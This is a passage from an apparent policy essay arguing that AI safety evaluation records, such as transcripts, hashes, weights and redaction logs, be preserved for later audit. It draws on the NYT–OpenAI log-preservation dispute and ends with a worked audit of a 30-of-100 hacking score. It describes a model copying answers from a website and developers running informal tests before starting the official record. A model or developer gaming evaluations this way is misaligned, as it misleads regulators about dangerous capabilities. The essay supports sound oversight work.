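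The court also had a reason to preserve deleted conversations in particular. In June 2025 the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the preservation order in place. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the surviving logs would understate the infringement. Deletions from an evaluation record can distort it in the same way.

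The two sides later agreed on a narrower arrangement, which Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025) describe in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI's general duty to save new logs ended in September 2025, but the company still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to continue saving data from certain accounts. The exclusion protected people in those countries but left the court with less evidence about how they had used ChatGPT.

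Keeping the logs didn't end the dispute over them. OpenAI resisted an order to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, 2025). It delivered the sample in December 2025, allegedly redacted so heavily that the court called it unusable (Сизов, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, 2026). In July 2026 the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and hiding its ability to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI rejects the accusations (24matins, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*, 2026).

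Hashes and a redaction log might have narrowed this dispute. With hashes from the day OpenAI set the conversations aside, the court could have checked whether anyone had replaced a file in the sample. A redaction log could have shown what kind of information the company had removed before anyone received the 20 million conversations.

Safety evaluations usually contain much less personal data, because the testers write most of the prompts. Real people's data can still appear when an agent visits live websites or an evaluator replays users' conversations. Evaluators can often use invented people instead. Where they can't, they should store the personal material separately, with its own deletion date, so that removing one conversation leaves the rest of the record intact. If the law requires deletion sooner, the holder should comply and log the deletion. This may remove the run an auditor most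 wants to read, and the preservation requirement can't prevent that.

### Whether developers would test less

A developer's lawyers might see every saved transcript as possible evidence against the company. Suppose one developer runs 50 tests and gets an alarming result in one, while a less careful rival runs only two. After an accident, the careful developer would have the more embarrassing files. If courts punish it for knowing about the danger, other companies may test less, keep worrying results out of writing, or discuss them only by phone.

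The rule would reduce this temptation by making the record a condition of using the result. A developer that wanted to tell a regulator its model was below a danger limit would have to run the test and keep the evidence. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to test them. Lawmakers could give some liability protection to a company that recorded an alarming result and acted on it promptly. California and New York already make an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

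These measures wouldn't cover informal tests that a company never intends to cite. Staff could try out a model's hacking ability first and start the official record only once they expected a good score. A law could require developers to record all tests for certain dangers, but inspectors would struggle to enforce it. It would also be hard to measure how much testing the rule had discouraged, since tests that never took place leave no records.

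### The burden on small evaluators

Storage would be affordable even for a two-person team, but the yearly checks, security and redaction might not be. If only large firms could meet the requirement, developers would face fewer critics. Dong and colleagues warn against checklists so demanding that they burden researchers with few resources. They say their own checklist should be treated by reviewers as a reporting requirement, not as grounds for rejecting a paper.

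The grades would remove most of the burden from independent research. A small team that found a dangerous ability would need to keep only its outputs, results and settings, and testing software such as Inspect can save much of this automatically. When a developer relies on an outside evaluation to release a model, the developer should pay for the more expensive duties, perhaps through a fee to the archive, so that the evaluator doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill for years after the test.

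Developers' money might still make evaluators cautious, and small teams would probably make more record-keeping mistakes than large ones. A regulator shouldn't ignore a credible warning because the team that raised it forgot to save a container image. The regulator could ask the developer to repeat the test while the model is still available.

### Old records or new tests

Preserving old evaluations can seem like a poor use of money because developers replace their models so quickly. People are mostly at risk from the models they use today. A hacking score from 2027 will be of little use in judging a model released in 2030, and an engineer who spends a month making old software run could test the new model instead. Facchini's finding that audit results can expire when a provider changes a model also supports frequent testing.

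This objection is strongest against keeping retired models constantly available, which could cost millions of dollars for one large model. Under the rule, developers therefore store the weights and reload them only on request. Storage takes very little money away from new tests. It can also make the new results more useful, because an evaluator with the old tasks can test the old and new models under similar conditions.

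A new test also can't show whether a developer had good grounds for an earlier release. After an accident, investigators need to know what the developer had tested and found. Old outputs can also be used to check an analysis for mistakes. Sarkar's recheck found flaws this way without any new measurements, while a new ranking of the models still available could have repeated them.

An evaluator will still sometimes lack the resources to do both a yearly check of an old record and a test of an important new model. The new test should usually come first. The evaluator could postpone the check and log the delay, as long as the files remain safe.

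### The 30-of-100 claim after five years

Suppose that in January 2027 a developer reports that its model solved 30 of 100 hacking tasks, well below its danger limit of 50, and releases the model on that basis. The top grade applies because the release relied on this result. The developer withdraws the model in July 2028, so everyone must keep the record until July 2038. In 2029 the developer has to delete the files and transcripts for five tasks because they contain a real company's private data.

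An auditor arrives in January 2032, after someone uses an old copy of the model in an attack. The hashes and timestamps show that nobody has changed the remaining files since before publication. The plan called for one attempt at each task, and the record contains 100 results. She reads the 95 surviving transcripts and sorts the tasks as follows.

| What happened | Tasks | Original result |
|---|---|---|
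| Model broke into the target | 25 | Solved |
| Model copied the flag from a website | 3 | Solved |
| Transcript deleted in 2029 | 2 | Solved |
| Transcript deleted in 2029 | 3 | Failed |
| Target machine wasn't working | 4 | Failed |
| Model refused | 12 | Failed |
| Model ran out of budget | 9 | Failed |
| Model tried and failed within the limits | 42 | Failed |

The developer counted correctly, since the scorer did mark 30 tasks as solved. But the auditor can confirm only 25 genuine successes and 42 genuine failures. The other 33 tasks don't show what the model could do. Taking the confirmed results as they stand, the number of tasks $A$ within its ability satisfies

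$$25 \le A \le 25 + 33 = 58.$$

The danger limit of 50 falls inside this range, so the record alone doesn't support the developer's conclusion. If the developer had kept only its report, the auditor would have seen the 30 and couldn't have discovered the problem.

She can now ask for a much smaller rerun. Five of the 33 uncertain tasks no longer exist, which leaves 28. The developer reloads the weights, and she checks their hash against the one in the 2027 report. She then runs the open-weight substitute on the 95 surviving tasks. It solves about as many as it did in 2027, so the target machines probably still work as they did then. Finally, she tests the old model on the 28 tasks with its safeguards off, no web access and a larger budget.

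If the model solves $n$ of the 28, its total lies between $25 + n$ and $30 + n$, depending on the five lost tasks. With $n = 10$, for example, the range is 35 to 40, so the developer's conclusion was right, although its score understated the model's ability. The total stays below the limit of 50 if $n$ is 19 or less, and reaches it if $n$ is 25 or more. If $n$ is between 20 and 24, she can't tell whether the model reached the limit, because the results that would settle it were deleted. She should also repeat some of the other 67 tasks, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

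Even this unusually good record would leave some questions open. Without attestation, she can't prove that the stored weights produced the 2027 transcripts, though similar behaviour on the repeated tasks would make it more likely. She can't rule out informal tests before the developer registered its plan. A better scaffold might have solved some of the 42 failed tasks, and success on contest puzzles may not predict success in attacks on real companies. She would need logs from the attacker's computers to find out whether this model carried out the 2032 attack, and no rule for evaluators could have preserved those logs.
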